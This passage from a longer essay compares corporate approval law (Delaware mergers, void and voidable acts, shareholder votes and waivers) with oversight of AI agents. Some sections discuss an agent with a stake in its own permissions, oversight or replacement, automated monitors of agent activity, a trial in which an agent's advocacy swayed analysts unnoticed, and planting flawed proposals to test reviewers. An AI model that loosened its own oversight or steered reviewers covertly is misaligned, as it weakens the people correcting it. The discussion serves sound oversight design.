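Limits on AI agents should also identify these decisions by their subject, instead of relying on the agent to declare an interest. Unlike a director, who knows what she owns, an agent may have no reliable way to detect that its training has biased it towards its maker's products.

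### Who should decide instead

The chain could ask a second AI system to approve changes to the first one's permissions. This would be fast, but a copy of the same model is likely to share the first one's faults, so it would lack independence, as Tesla's pay committee did. A system from a different maker would be better, but asking a person is simpler for decisions that come up only a few times a year.

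AI companies face the problem on a much larger scale, because they use AI agents to help build and test new AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues report that people still make the most important decisions about whether to proceed, including model releases, but other AI systems do most of the routine checking. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. An agent that approved its own successor, or reduced the oversight of agents like itself, would have a stake in the decision because of its position, even if it had no wish to survive.

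Delaware's third route, proving fairness afterwards, is poorly suited to AI agents. In the Tesla trial, McCormick could question the directors' account of the negotiations because she had their testimony and 1,704 exhibits. Kolt warns that AI agents may make decisions that people can't interpret, so a judge or user might have much less evidence of the agent's reasons. The agent's principal should therefore approve any decision in which the agent has a stake before it takes effect.

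The category has to stay fairly narrow, however, because in a loose sense the agent has a stake in everything it does, just as a chief executive has a stake in every new shop. A good flour order, for example, makes the chain more likely to renew the agent's subscription. The rule should cover only decisions that directly change the agent's powers, oversight or replacement, or that send business to its maker.

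A rule can also treat increases and reductions differently. Shareholders don't need protection from a chief executive who takes a pay cut. Similarly, an agent could lower its own spending limit at once and tell the purchasing manager afterwards, but it would need her approval to raise the limit again.

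## How approval is obtained, and what follows when it is missing

Once a company knows who must approve a decision, it has to get the approval properly. It also needs to know what happens to a deal that goes ahead without approval.

### The steps of a merger

In a Delaware merger, the board first passes a resolution, then shareholders receive notice and vote. The directors must disclose with the notice every fact that would matter to a reasonable voter. After the vote, the company certifies the result and files the merger agreement, or a shorter certificate, with the state. The merger takes effect on filing unless the filed document names a later time.

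The board goes first so that shareholders vote on a text that it has studied and is prepared to recommend. Ken Moelis's agreement with his bank reversed this order for some decisions by requiring the board to get his written consent before acting. Lawyers had doubted that even a charter could require such consent for mergers and charter amendments. Laster reads the Delaware Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in the Moelis case as removing that doubt.

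The state's filing office does not count votes, so the company must count them correctly. As in the bakery merger, approval requires a majority of all the shares. If a company has 100 million shares, 48 million votes in favour are not enough, even with only 22 million against.

If 70 million shares vote, the board needs about 71% of the votes cast. If only 55 million vote, it needs 91%, and if fewer than half of all shares vote, it cannot win. Companies therefore often hire firms to call shareholders who have not voted yet.

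### Approving without the facts

The best-known case on uninformed approval is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, and was close to retirement. In September 1980 he suggested to the financier Jay Pritzker that Pritzker buy the company for $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had checked whether a buyer could repay the necessary loans at that price, but nobody had worked out what the company was worth.

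Pritzker wanted an answer within three days. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for a Saturday, on one day's notice, and most of the directors learned its purpose only when they arrived. He spoke for twenty minutes, and after about two hours they approved the merger without a valuation and without having read the agreement. Van Gorkom, who had not read it either, signed it that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera season.

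The Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent. The directors had relied on the gap between $55 and the market price, but the price of a single share is weak evidence of what a buyer would pay for control of the whole company.

The directors also relied on the shareholder vote, in which about 70% of all outstanding shares had approved the merger. The court gave this vote no weight because the shareholders did not know how uninformed the board had been. In a passage Laster quotes, the court said directors may not leave shareholders to make an "unadvised decision" about a merger.

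The merger had closed years earlier, so the remedy was money, and the defendants settled for $23.5 million. The decision frightened boards, and the following year the legislature let companies protect directors from damages for carelessness.

The dissenting judges thought the directors knew the business well enough to recognise a good price. They may have been right about the price, but shareholders who vote on a deal after the board has approved it will usually assume that the board looked into it. If the board did not, its approval falsely reassures them, even if the price turns out to be fair.

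### Approving an unfinished agreement

Trans Union's directors had not read the agreement they approved, and Activision's directors approved one that was not finished. The Activision case, *Sjunde AP-fonden v. Activision Blizzard*, concerned Microsoft's $68.7 billion purchase of the video game company and is included in Richards, Layton & Finger's *Recent Decisions of Delaware Courts* (2025).

Activision's board approved a draft of its merger agreement with Microsoft on 17 January 2022, the day before the companies signed. The draft lacked the disclosure letter, in which a seller lists the exceptions to its promises about the business, and the charter of the company that would survive the merger. The companies had not yet agreed whether Activision could pay dividends while the deal was pending, and the board left that point to a committee.

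More than 98% of the votes cast favoured the merger. A Swedish pension fund sued, and Chancellor McCormick refused in February 2024 to dismiss its claims. She held that a board must approve at least an "essentially complete" version of a merger agreement. This draft might fall short of that standard on the facts the fund alleged. A committee might also have lacked the power to settle the dividend term, because the full board has to approve a merger agreement. The shareholders' notice was also flawed, because the attached copy of the agreement still omitted the surviving company's charter.

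The ruling worried lawyers because boards commonly approve a nearly final draft and let their advisers finish it overnight. Microsoft had completed its purchase four months before the ruling, and many older mergers might have had the same defect.

The legislature responded within months with section 147 of the Delaware Code. Since August 2024, a board may approve an agreement in final or "substantially final" form. According to the bill's notes, a draft is substantially final if it contains all the material terms, or if the board can determine them from other information it has. A board that is unsure can approve the agreement again at any time before the filing takes effect. Under related amendments, the disclosure letter is normally not part of the agreement the board must approve, and the agreement for most buyouts no longer needs to include the surviving company's charter.

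The new standard is similar to McCormick's. Its main benefit is that it settles which papers can be missing. The bakery chain's board could approve a draft that sets the price at $45 a share but lacks the list of shop leases. It could not leave the price blank for the chief executive to fill in. In *Jackson v. Turnbull* (1994), the Court of Chancery held a merger void because the board had let somebody else set the price.

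### Void and voidable acts

A void act never has legal effect, and nobody, including a court, can repair it. A voidable act has legal effect until somebody successfully challenges it. In the meantime, the company can correct the defect or defend the act by showing, for example, that the challenger accepted it or waited too long.

In *Nevins v. Bryan* (2005), a company elected directors at a special meeting on two days' notice, although its bylaws required ten. The election was voidable. The company could have held the same meeting lawfully eight days later, and shareholders can waive notice.

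Voidness had much harsher consequences at STAAR Surgical, which makes lenses for eye surgery. The chief executive guaranteed the company's debt, and in return the board gave him preferred shares with extra votes. Two years later he used those votes to replace the board, and one of the ousted directors sued. The charter allowed the board to create preferred shares but did not mention voting rights, so the Delaware Supreme Court held in 1990 that the votes were void. The chief executive argued that the directors he removed had promised him control, but the court answered that breaking such a promise would not make the votes valid.

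He had also converted preferred shares into ordinary ones. The court held in 1991 that the ordinary shares were void as well, because the board had never formally adopted the resolution creating the preferred shares.

If shares are void, directors elected with those shares' votes may not validly hold office, and a merger those directors approved may also be invalid. Lawyers call this the domino effect. An error in a few lines of paperwork can surface ten years later, when a buyer's lawyers check whether the company's shares were validly issued.

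### The Moelis ruling

The lawsuit over Ken Moelis's vetoes depended on whether they were void or voidable. The Court of Chancery held that they were void, so it did not matter how long the plaintiff had waited to sue. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 20 January 2026, in an opinion by Justice Gary Traynor (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*).

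The justices asked whether the bank could lawfully have achieved the same result another way, and did not decide whether a private agreement was a lawful way to create the vetoes. Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026) explains that the plaintiff had to show that no other lawful way existed, and failed. Because the bank could have put similar vetoes in its charter, the agreement was only voidable, even if it conflicted with the board's power to manage under section 141(a).

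That allowed the bank to rely on laches, a defence against people who delay unreasonably before suing. The bank had signed the agreement in April 2014 and described it in the prospectus for its share listing. The plaintiff, a pension fund that had owned shares since 2014, sued in March 2023. The court borrowed a three-year limit from another statute, so the time for a general challenge had run out in 2017.

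The fund replied that the vetoes were a continuing wrong because they restricted the board every day. The court disagreed (DLA Piper, 2026). The only wrongful act the fund alleged was the signing of the agreement, and the agreement's later effects did not restart the time limit for suing. The fund lost the case, and its lawyers lost a $6 million fee award. A shareholder can still challenge a particular use of the vetoes, such as a refusal to let the board sell a failing division.

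Laches was fair to this fund, which had nearly nine years to read a public document. The doctrine is harder on someone who bought shares in 2018, because under the court's reasoning the time for a general challenge had already passed. But that buyer could have read about the vetoes before buying and paid less.

The law professor Ann Lipton called the court's reasoning "unsatisfying" in Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits*. She objected that the court did not distinguish between the different ways of creating a veto, or decide whether a private contract could lawfully create one. The distinction matters because normally only a veto written into the charter needs a shareholder vote.

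### Hypothetical legal significance

Laster had written the decisions that the Supreme Court reversed. When he approved the Goosehead settlement five months later, he named the Court's new test "hypothetical legal significance". The name plays on independent legal significance, the doctrine that saved the asset sale in *Hariton*. Under the new test, a company that breaks the rules of one section can point to a different section it might have used.

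His example is a share split. A company with two classes of shares can double its number of shares by amending its charter, which needs a shareholder vote, or by paying a dividend in new shares, which does not. Suppose it chooses the amendment, does not get enough votes, and splits the shares anyway. Under the older doctrine, the split was void because the company did not get the vote that its chosen route required. Now the company can apparently argue that it could have paid the dividend instead, so the split is voidable and the company may be able to save it.

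Laster welcomes this even though it overturned his own rulings. He had argued, without success, that the domino effect was a reason for courts to stop treating more and more acts as void. He thinks the cases that created the problem, including both *STAAR Surgical* decisions, would come out differently today. The test also does away with old statements that fraud and bad faith make an act void even though a company can forgive both. And it suits a legal system that increasingly treats a company as a set of contracts, since it makes courts less likely to upset arrangements people have relied on.

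He also concedes that *Nevins* was a weak foundation for a general test, because it concerned notice, which shareholders can waive anyway. He doubts that *Abercrombie*, the 1956 decision that had long protected boards against outside control, is still good law on voidness.

A further difficulty arises when the missing step is somebody's consent. The share dividend needed no vote, so nobody lost a veto when the company used the wrong procedure. STAAR Surgical could instead have amended its charter, but only with the approval of the shareholders it had left out. If a court accepts that alternative as an excuse too, a company can defend nearly any unapproved act by saying that it could have asked for approval.

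The shareholders in such a case can still have the act annulled, but they now have to notice the breach and sue in time, whereas before the company had to ask for their approval. This is tolerable when the act is public, as the Moelis agreement was. It would be a poor rule for an act the managers had kept quiet about, but Delaware courts can extend the time limit when a wrong was hidden.

### Approval after the event

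A company that discovers a missing approval can often obtain it later. Sections 204 and 205 of the Delaware Code, in force since 2014, provide two ways to do this.

Under section 204, the company itself repairs the act. The board adopts a resolution that identifies the act, its date and what went wrong. If the act needed a shareholder vote, the shareholders vote on the repair. If it needed a filing, the company files a certificate of validation. The act then counts as valid from its original date. Anyone who objects generally has 120 days to challenge the repair in court.

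Section 205 lets the Court of Chancery validate the act instead. The judge can consider whether the people who approved it believed they were following the rules, whether the company has treated it as valid since, and who would be harmed by validating it or by refusing to. Lordstown Motors, an electric truck maker, used Section 205 in 2023 after a ruling in another company's case cast doubt on the vote that authorised many of its shares. The court validated the shares because investors had been trading them for more than two years believing they were valid.

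These sections apply only when somebody invokes them, and only to acts that the company tried to carry out. Laster therefore expects the Moelis test to help companies more often, since a company can raise it as a defence without first repairing the act. But the test only makes the act voidable, while a successful repair makes it valid.

A company also cannot use section 204 to override a refusal to consent. In *Nguyen v. View* (2017), the majority shareholder of a glass company withdrew his consent to a round of financing. The company went ahead anyway, and raised roughly $500 million more in later rounds while the dispute was in arbitration. The arbitrator found the withdrawal valid, which put all the later shares in doubt. The company tried to use section 204, but the Court of Chancery held that the section was for mistakes. The majority shareholder had deliberately refused, so there was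 no failed approval to correct.

This seems the right limit, although it was expensive for the later investors. If a company could undo a refusal by changing who holds the votes and asking again, a manager who expected a "no" would do better to act before asking for approval.

The legislature can also validate acts after the fact, as it did in 2024 when it allowed agreements like Moelis's. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* describes that change as retroactive except for lawsuits that were already finished or pending, while Akin Gump describes it as not retroactive.

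### Outsiders and apparent authority

So far the dispute has been among people inside the company. An unapproved deal often also involves an outsider, who may not know that approval was missing.

Suppose the bakery chain's board has told its regional managers to ask before signing any lease, and one of them signs a ten-year lease without asking. The chain is probably still bound, because he has the title of regional manager, uses the company's letterhead, and has signed leases with this landlord before.

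Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent can bind the principal if something the principal said or did leads the outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Here the chain gave the manager his title and honoured his earlier leases. The manager's own assurance that he had permission would not be enough, since otherwise any swindler could create his own authority. The chain can then claim its loss from the manager, because he disobeyed it.

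The landlord loses this protection if he knew about the board's instruction, or if the deal was so unusual that he should have checked. For example, nobody could reasonably believe that a regional manager may sell all forty bakeries.

Some companies try to protect themselves by stating in their founding agreement that any unapproved act is void. CompoSecure, which makes metal payment cards, had such a clause. It was a limited liability company, a form with more freedom than a corporation to write its own rules. It hired another firm to find customers, then refused to pay the commission, arguing that the contract lacked the necessary internal approvals. In 2018 the Delaware Supreme Court held that if the clause covered the sales contract, the contract was void and the company's later conduct could not ratify it. The lower court then found that the clause did not cover the contract, so the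 company had to pay.

That result was fortunate for the salesmen, who could hardly have known which approvals CompoSecure required. A company with such a clause could sign a contract, wait to see whether it was profitable, and use the missing approval to escape it if it was not. Laster notes that the legislature has since abolished this kind of incurable voidness.

### Who bears the loss

The choice among these rules depends mostly on who should pay for the mistake. Suppose a manager at a bakery chain orders custom ovens for $400,000 without the required board approval. The supplier spends $300,000 building them and could resell them for only $120,000. They are worth $250,000 to the chain.

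| Legal effect of the order | What happens | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | The chain owes nothing and the supplier keeps the ovens | The supplier, $180,000 |
| Reversible on challenge | The chain can cancel if it objects in time | The supplier if the chain cancels after the work is done; the chain if it waits too long |
| Binding, with a claim against the manager | The chain pays and takes the ovens | The chain, $150,000 less whatever it recovers from the manager |

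The chain chose the manager, wrote the limit and could have told the supplier about it, so for an ordinary purchase it should bear the loss. Its claim against the manager will not be worth much if he earns $90,000 a year. That shortfall is tolerable for an oven but not for the sale of the company, because no employee could repay the shareholders.

Treating an unapproved act as having no effect is much easier to justify for the largest decisions. A buyer of forty bakeries has lawyers, and a public statute requires the shareholder vote, so the buyer can easily ask for proof of the vote before paying. German law similarly distinguishes a sale of all the assets from a transfer that breaks only the unwritten rule.

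Reversing an unapproved decision works best when the person who should have approved it finds out quickly. If the chain cancels the ovens the day after ordering them, the supplier loses almost nothing, but cancelling after the supplier has finished them costs $180,000. A company that wants the right to cancel should send every large order to the board on the day it is signed, and give the board a few days to object before the supplier starts work.

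## Whether approvals are a real check

A company can get every approval the law requires without anybody examining the decision closely. Critics of merger votes say this usually happens, because shareholders approve nearly every merger that a board puts to them.

### Why shareholders say yes

Thomas, Cox and Mondino (2019) make this criticism of votes by shareholders of companies being bought in *Understanding the (IR)Relevance of Shareholder Votes on M&A Deals*, using evidence from 852 mergers between 2000 and 2015. *Is a Fully Informed Shareholder Vote M&A’s “Sacred Cow”?* (2019), a post on a blog for deal lawyers, quotes their conclusion that "a very large thumb on the scale" pushes deals towards approval, whether or not anyone has alleged wrongdoing.

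Part of the explanation is that shares change hands before the vote. Once a company announces a merger, hedge funds called merger arbitrageurs buy shares from long-term investors, and these purchases can amount to 40 or 50% of the company.

Suppose the bakery shares trade at $40 and a buyer offers $45. An arbitrageur who buys at $44 after the announcement makes $1 a share if the merger closes and loses $4 if it fails and the price falls back to $40. So he will vote yes even if he suspects that a long-term owner would do better to keep the shares. If funds like his hold 40% of the shares, the board needs the votes of only about a sixth of the rest for a majority.

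Thomas and his co-authors find that this change of ownership makes approval more likely. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because arbitrageurs also look for deals they expect to close. The long-term investors sell to them voluntarily.

Courts also sometimes read too much into a yes vote. In Delaware, if there is no conflicted controlling shareholder, approval of a deal by informed, uncoerced and disinterested shareholders protects the directors from claims that they breached their duties. *Explicit and Implicit Bundling in Shareholder Voting on Cleansing Acts* criticises this because one vote then decides both whether the deal goes ahead and whether the directors are protected. A bakery shareholder who thinks the directors bargained lazily still has a good reason to accept $45 for a $40 share, so her yes vote is almost no evidence that they bargained well.

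An approval rate of nearly 100% may mean that the vote works, because directors who know that shareholders would reject a bad deal won't propose one. But shareholders who never read the papers would produce the same rate, so we need other evidence to choose between the two explanations.

### Acquisitions around the British threshold

The best evidence is about the buyer's shareholders in acquisitions. They often have no vote in America, but in Britain they had one on acquisitions above the old 25% threshold.

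Becht, Polo and Rossi (2016), in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*, used that threshold as a kind of natural experiment. They started from a random half of the acquisitions that non-financial companies on London's main market made between 1992 and 2010. Of the 1,264 deals left after further exclusions, 383 needed a shareholder vote, and shareholders voted down none of them.

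If those shareholders had been passive, the deals that needed a vote should have been no better for the buyer than the deals that didn't. The researchers measured this by the change in the buyer's share price, relative to the market, over the three days around the announcement. The average gain was 2.5% for deals with a vote and 0.8% for deals without one. The average deal with a vote gained the buyer's shareholders $41.2 million, while the average deal without one lost them $3.9 million.

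Large acquisitions may differ from small ones in other ways, so the researchers also compared deals just under the 25% threshold, priced above 15% of the buyer's market value, with deals just over it, priced below 35%. The gap widened slightly, to 3% against 0.8%. They then combined four official measures of size into one score and looked for a jump at exactly 25%. They found a jump, though they could run this test on only 174 deals near the threshold.

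Deals did not cluster just below the threshold, so buyers do not seem to have skewed the comparison by shrinking their deals to 24% to avoid the vote. Deals were not scarce just above the threshold either, which suggests that the vote did not make buyers drop them.

Becht and colleagues conclude that the vote worked by holding down the price. Buyers that needed a vote paid smaller premiums for listed targets. In 14 of the 20 cases where such a buyer withdrew, it did so because it had lost to a rival that did not need a vote. A chief executive who has to win a vote can truthfully tell the seller that his shareholders won't accept a higher price.

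The insurer Prudential's attempt to buy AIG's Asian life insurance business in 2010 shows how shareholders can stop a deal without defeating it in a vote. Prudential's shares fell 22% relative to the market in two days, a firm that advises institutions on how to vote recommended rejecting the deal, and a hedge fund publicly opposed it. The chief executive asked for a lower price, AIG refused, and the deal collapsed. In *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?* (2019), a later summary of the same research, Polo, Becht and Rossi say top managers would see losing a vote as a strong sign of no confidence, so they try to find out early what their shareholders think.

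This is good evidence of deterrence, but it has limits. Deals above the threshold also came with a detailed circular to shareholders, which may explain some of the effect. Separating the effect of the circular from that of the vote matters now that Britain has kept disclosure and dropped the vote. A three-day price movement reflects only investors' forecast of how a deal will turn out. And a lower purchase price is a loss to the sellers, so part of the gain was a transfer from one set of shareholders to another.

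The result also applies most directly to deals near 25%. It is weaker evidence about a company buying something almost as large as itself, and it doesn't show how carefully the target's shareholders vote.

### Buyers who avoid the vote

An American buyer can usually avoid a shareholder vote, because the stock exchange rule depends on how many new shares the buyer issues. Becht and colleagues describe Kraft's 2010 bid for Cadbury. Kraft first planned to issue enough shares to need a vote, and sent out the voting papers. Its largest shareholder, Warren Buffett, who held 9.4%, then said the price was too high. Kraft changed the financing so it no longer needed the vote.

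This freedom makes American evidence hard to interpret. Several studies, including one by Burch, Morgan and Wolf in 2004, have compared deals that the buyer's shareholders voted on with deals they didn't. If the deals put to a vote look better, the vote may have improved them, or managers may have held votes only on deals they expected shareholders to like.

Hsieh and Wang reported in 2008 that deals financed to bypass a shareholder vote were more likely to reduce the buyer's value. This suggests that some managers take the vote seriously, since few people would rearrange a takeover's financing to avoid a vote they considered a formality. This inference is a bit uncertain, because skipping a shareholder meeting also saves time and money. The finding also doesn't show that a vote would have improved the same deals.

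The British study avoids the problem because buyers there could not choose whether to hold a vote. The American evidence is more useful as a warning about how to write the rule. A threshold based on the form of payment let Kraft avoid a vote, whereas a British buyer would have had to stay below the limits on several measures of size at once.

### Formal and real authority

In a 1997 article, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A principal with formal authority who knows less than her agent will often approve whatever the agent proposes, because the proposal is probably better than anything she could choose uninformed. The agent's real authority grows as she investigates less often.

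Suppose an ordering agent sends the bakery chain's purchasing manager 100 orders a month to approve. Eighty are good and earn the chain $100 each, while the other 20 are bad and lose it $300 each. She can tell them apart only by investigating, and she picks which ones to investigate at random.

| Orders she investigates | Bad orders stopped, on average | Orders that stand | Chain's gain, before the cost of checking |
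|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | $2,000 |
| 10% | 2 | 98 | $2,600 |
| 50% | 10 | 90 | $5,000 |
| All | 20 | 80 | $8,000 |

Approving everything unread earns the chain $2,000, which is better than refusing everything. Investigating an order saves $60 on average, so she should investigate every order if each investigation takes $25 worth of her time, but none if it takes $80. An approval can therefore become a formality because a proper check costs more than it saves, even if no one is lazy.

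The table also shows why an approval rate is hard to interpret. A manager who investigates one order in ten approves 98% of all orders, but so would a manager who investigates every order if the agent made only two bad proposals a month. A human buyer who knew that the manager checked everything might well stop proposing bad orders, and the approval rate would then rise because the check was working.

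More checking is not always better, even when it takes little effort. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects.

### Analysts working with an AI agent

The purchasing manager in this example recognises a bad order whenever she looks at one. Real reviewers may miss one, especially if the agent also wrote the justification for it.

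Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand it. At several points, they had to choose between two reasonable methods, such as measuring the crop per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

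For each choice, the researchers randomly picked which option the agent would favour and did not tell the analysts. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and give way if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. The figure would have been about 50% without the agent's influence. Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial, 60% of them switched when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

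Most analysts did not seem to notice how much the agent had influenced them. 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% credited it. About half of those who answered a survey afterwards thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. The agent had influenced these analysts about as much as the others, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian account. Asking reviewers whether they made up their own minds is therefore a poor way to find out.

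Another eleven analysts chose to work without an agent. Six of the eleven made serious errors of method, compared with three of the fifty who had an agent, and the group without agents took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. These figures don't show that the agent prevented errors, because the eleven made that choice themselves and were less experienced on average. The 86% figure doesn't depend on this comparison, since the researchers assigned the agents' preferences at random.

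The trial shows that an expert's agreement with an agent can be weak evidence that the expert would have reached the same answer alone. The 86% figure does not measure how often experts approve bad ideas. Both options were defensible, as TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes, so an analyst who accepted a sound argument did nothing wrong. The researchers also used only one task and made the agents' preferences stronger than they would normally be.

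TecnoAndroid describes an experiment from July 2026 that is closer to the case an approval is meant to catch, because the advice was deliberately wrong. Walter Quattrociocchi and two colleagues gave 3,132 participants difficult questions and always let them answer that they didn't know. Participants chose that option much less often when they saw wrong suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly.

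Professional skill may not protect a reviewer either. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. Six people is a very small group, but the result is a reason not to assume that senior reviewers are an exception.

The agents in Anthropic's trial had less influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured something else. In the main analysis, the effect on the recommendation as a whole narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

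According to Mediafax, the researchers explain that this decision depended more on the numerical results and on the programme's existing threshold for success. This suggests setting a measurable standard for an approval before the agent makes its case. Having an opinion in advance was not enough, given how many analysts switched. The standard also has to cover how the agent reached its figures, because an agent that influences the choice of method can influence the number the reviewer compares with the threshold.

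### Permission requests

Coding agents commonly ask for approval of much smaller things, such as running a command or changing a file. A user who gets dozens of these requests a day is like the purchasing manager with an $80 check. Most of the requests are harmless, and reading each one properly probably isn't worth the time.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six times as many hours at the company as employees did. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Pistillo and colleagues cite the same research as finding that agent sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for a person. Careful review therefore delays the work as well as taking up the reviewer's time.

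A user who approves 95 out of 100 requests may be carefully reviewing the requests of a good agent, or she may be clicking without reading. Comparing her responses to different requests would be more informative than counting her approvals. If she spends as long on a command that lists the files in a folder as on one that deletes a database, and approves both equally often, she is probably not reading either.

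The obvious way to get more careful review is to ask the approver less often. With an hour a day, she can spend one minute on each of sixty requests or ten minutes on each of six. Routine commands could go ahead under a standing approval, but someone would have to decide which commands are routine.

### Planting flawed proposals

A more direct test is to mix deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and count how many of the flawed ones reviewers reject. Pistillo and his co-authors suggest this for the decisions that AI companies reserve for people. They point out that American regulators already use similar tests. Airport security staff sometimes see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples for which only the test's organisers know the correct results.

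Suppose the bakery chain plants 20 bad orders over a year and the purchasing manager stops five. She has missed three-quarters of them, which is useful to know whatever her overall approval rate is.

Apollo Research, which published the proposal, has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures. It reports finding no published test of this kind on the people who review what those monitors flag.

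One weakness of the method is that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect the results to overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. That suspicion may be partly a benefit, because a reviewer who knows that any order could be a test has a reason to read them all.

A reviewer can get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the chain also has to count the good orders she turns down. The test includes only flaws that the tester thought of, and an agent may make mistakes that are harder to see. If she approves a planted order, somebody also has to stop it before the flour arrives.

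Rare decisions are the hardest to test. If a board catches eight of ten planted proposals, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Ten fake mergers would also far outnumber the real ones, so the directors would soon realise they were being tested. A company may have to rely on rehearsals with proposals everyone knows are invented, and accept that the directors will be more careful than usual.

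### What makes an approval work

The British vote seems to have restrained buyers, although shareholders never used it to reject a deal. The shareholders would have borne the loss from a bad purchase, and professional advisers read the papers for them. Managers could not easily avoid the vote and had good reason to fear losing it. An arbitrageur's vote on a merger is a weaker check, because he gains from approval even when the price is too low for a long-term owner.

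A refusal also has to have consequences for the proposer. A chief executive who loses a vote may lose his job, but an ordering agent can send the same order again a minute later. If the purchasing manager investigates half of all requests and forgets which ones she refused, a bad order has a seven in eight chance of getting through within three attempts. The chain can easily prevent this by keeping a record of refusals and sending her any repeated request with the earlier refusal attached.

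The manager needs some information that the agent did not select, such as last month's sales or a price from another supplier. She also needs to know what would make her refuse a large order, and she could write this down before she reads the agent's case for it. If she can't think of anything, her approval adds no protection, and the chain could drop it.

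## Whether the protected party may waive its approval rights

A purchasing manager who finds that her approvals add nothing may want to stop giving them. What she gives up depends on how she does it. She can consent to one decision she knows about, such as Tuesday's flour order. She can give standing consent to a class of future decisions, such as every flour order under $500, until she says otherwise. Or she can permanently give up the right to be asked.

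Company law allows shareholders to consent to a known decision, as they do when they vote for a merger. In Delaware, a shareholder who votes for a merger loses the right to have a court appraise her shares in it, which seems fair because she has seen the price. Standing consent to future decisions and permanently giving up the right to approve them are harder to justify, because she agrees before anyone knows what the decisions will be.

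### Giving up appraisal in advance

In 2008 the investment firms Carlyle and J.H. Whitney bought a majority of Authentix, a private company whose previous owners kept minority stakes. Carlyle insisted that every shareholder sign an agreement that if the board and the new majority approved a sale, the other shareholders would consent to it and "refrain" from seeking appraisal.

In September 2017 the board recommended a merger. Carlyle approved it in writing the next day, and the deal closed that day. The minority shareholders heard about it afterwards. Nearly all the money went to the preferred shares, leaving little or nothing for the ordinary shares, so the minority asked a court to value their stock.

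The Delaware Supreme Court held the shareholders to their promise by four votes to one. They had argued that nobody can knowingly give up a claim about a deal that does not exist yet. Justice Montgomery-Reeves (2021) replied in *Manti Holdings, LLC v. Authentix Acquisition Company, Inc* that arbitration clauses would fail by the same reasoning, since people sign them before they have a dispute. These shareholders could also easily foresee that the promise would matter when Carlyle approved a merger at a price they thought too low.

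The ruling has several limits. These shareholders were sophisticated and informed, had lawyers and bargaining power, and got Carlyle's funding in return. Montgomery-Reeves indicated that a court might not enforce the same promise against a small investor who took no part in the negotiations, or against someone with no power to change the contract. The promise was also personal, so it may not bind people who buy the shares later.

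She added that shareholders may be unable to waive some rights in advance, such as those used to police misconduct or take part in governance. Appraisal was different because its main purpose is to pay people for their shares. So *Manti* does not establish that shareholders can give up their vote on a merger. In practice they can come close to giving it up, because the Authentix agreement also required them to consent to the sale, and Delaware lets shareholders promise each other how they will vote.

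Justice Valihura dissented, partly because she thought the agreement did not clearly say that the promise outlasted the sale. She was also uneasy about a contract that changed statutory rights in advance for all of a company's stock.

### A promise not to sue

Two years later, in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P., et al. v. Rich, et al* (Laster, 2023), the Court of Chancery considered a waiver of a weightier right. Venture capital funds had put almost $39 million into Fugue, a cloud security start-up. By early 2021 Fugue needed cash and had failed to find a buyer. An investor named George Rich offered to lead a group that would put in about $8 million, but on harsh terms. The funds' preferred shares would become ordinary ones, and the funds would accept a drag-along right, which obliges minority shareholders to join a sale that the majority approves. They would also promise not to sue over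 such a sale, even for breach of fiduciary duty.

The funds signed. A potential buyer contacted Fugue that June, and the two independent directors resigned in July. The three remaining directors then approved issuing more preferred shares at the April price to buyers who included Rich and another director. They also granted themselves large blocks of options. Fugue was sold for $120 million in February 2022, and the funds sued.

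Laster held that the promise was valid because it was narrow. It covered only a sale that met eight criteria, whereas a general promise never to sue for breach of duty would have been "a non-starter". He drew six factors from *Manti*:

- whether there is a written contract
- how clear the waiver is
- whether the shareholder understood what it meant
- whether she could have refused
- whether she got something in return
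- how sophisticated she is.

All six factors weighed against the funds. They knew this kind of clause from NVCA's model agreement, and they could have blocked Rich's deal, financed Fugue themselves or invested alongside him. Laster warned that courts would still scrutinize such promises, and that even a narrow one would probably be unreasonable for retail shareholders.

The funds could still continue their lawsuit, because a promise not to sue cannot protect people who cause harm intentionally, and the alleged facts suggested that the directors might have acted in bad faith. This seems the right limit on waiver, since the funds could estimate the risk that Rich would sell too cheaply but could hardly estimate the risk of deliberate wrongdoing by people who had not yet joined the board.

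### Rights that owners cannot give up

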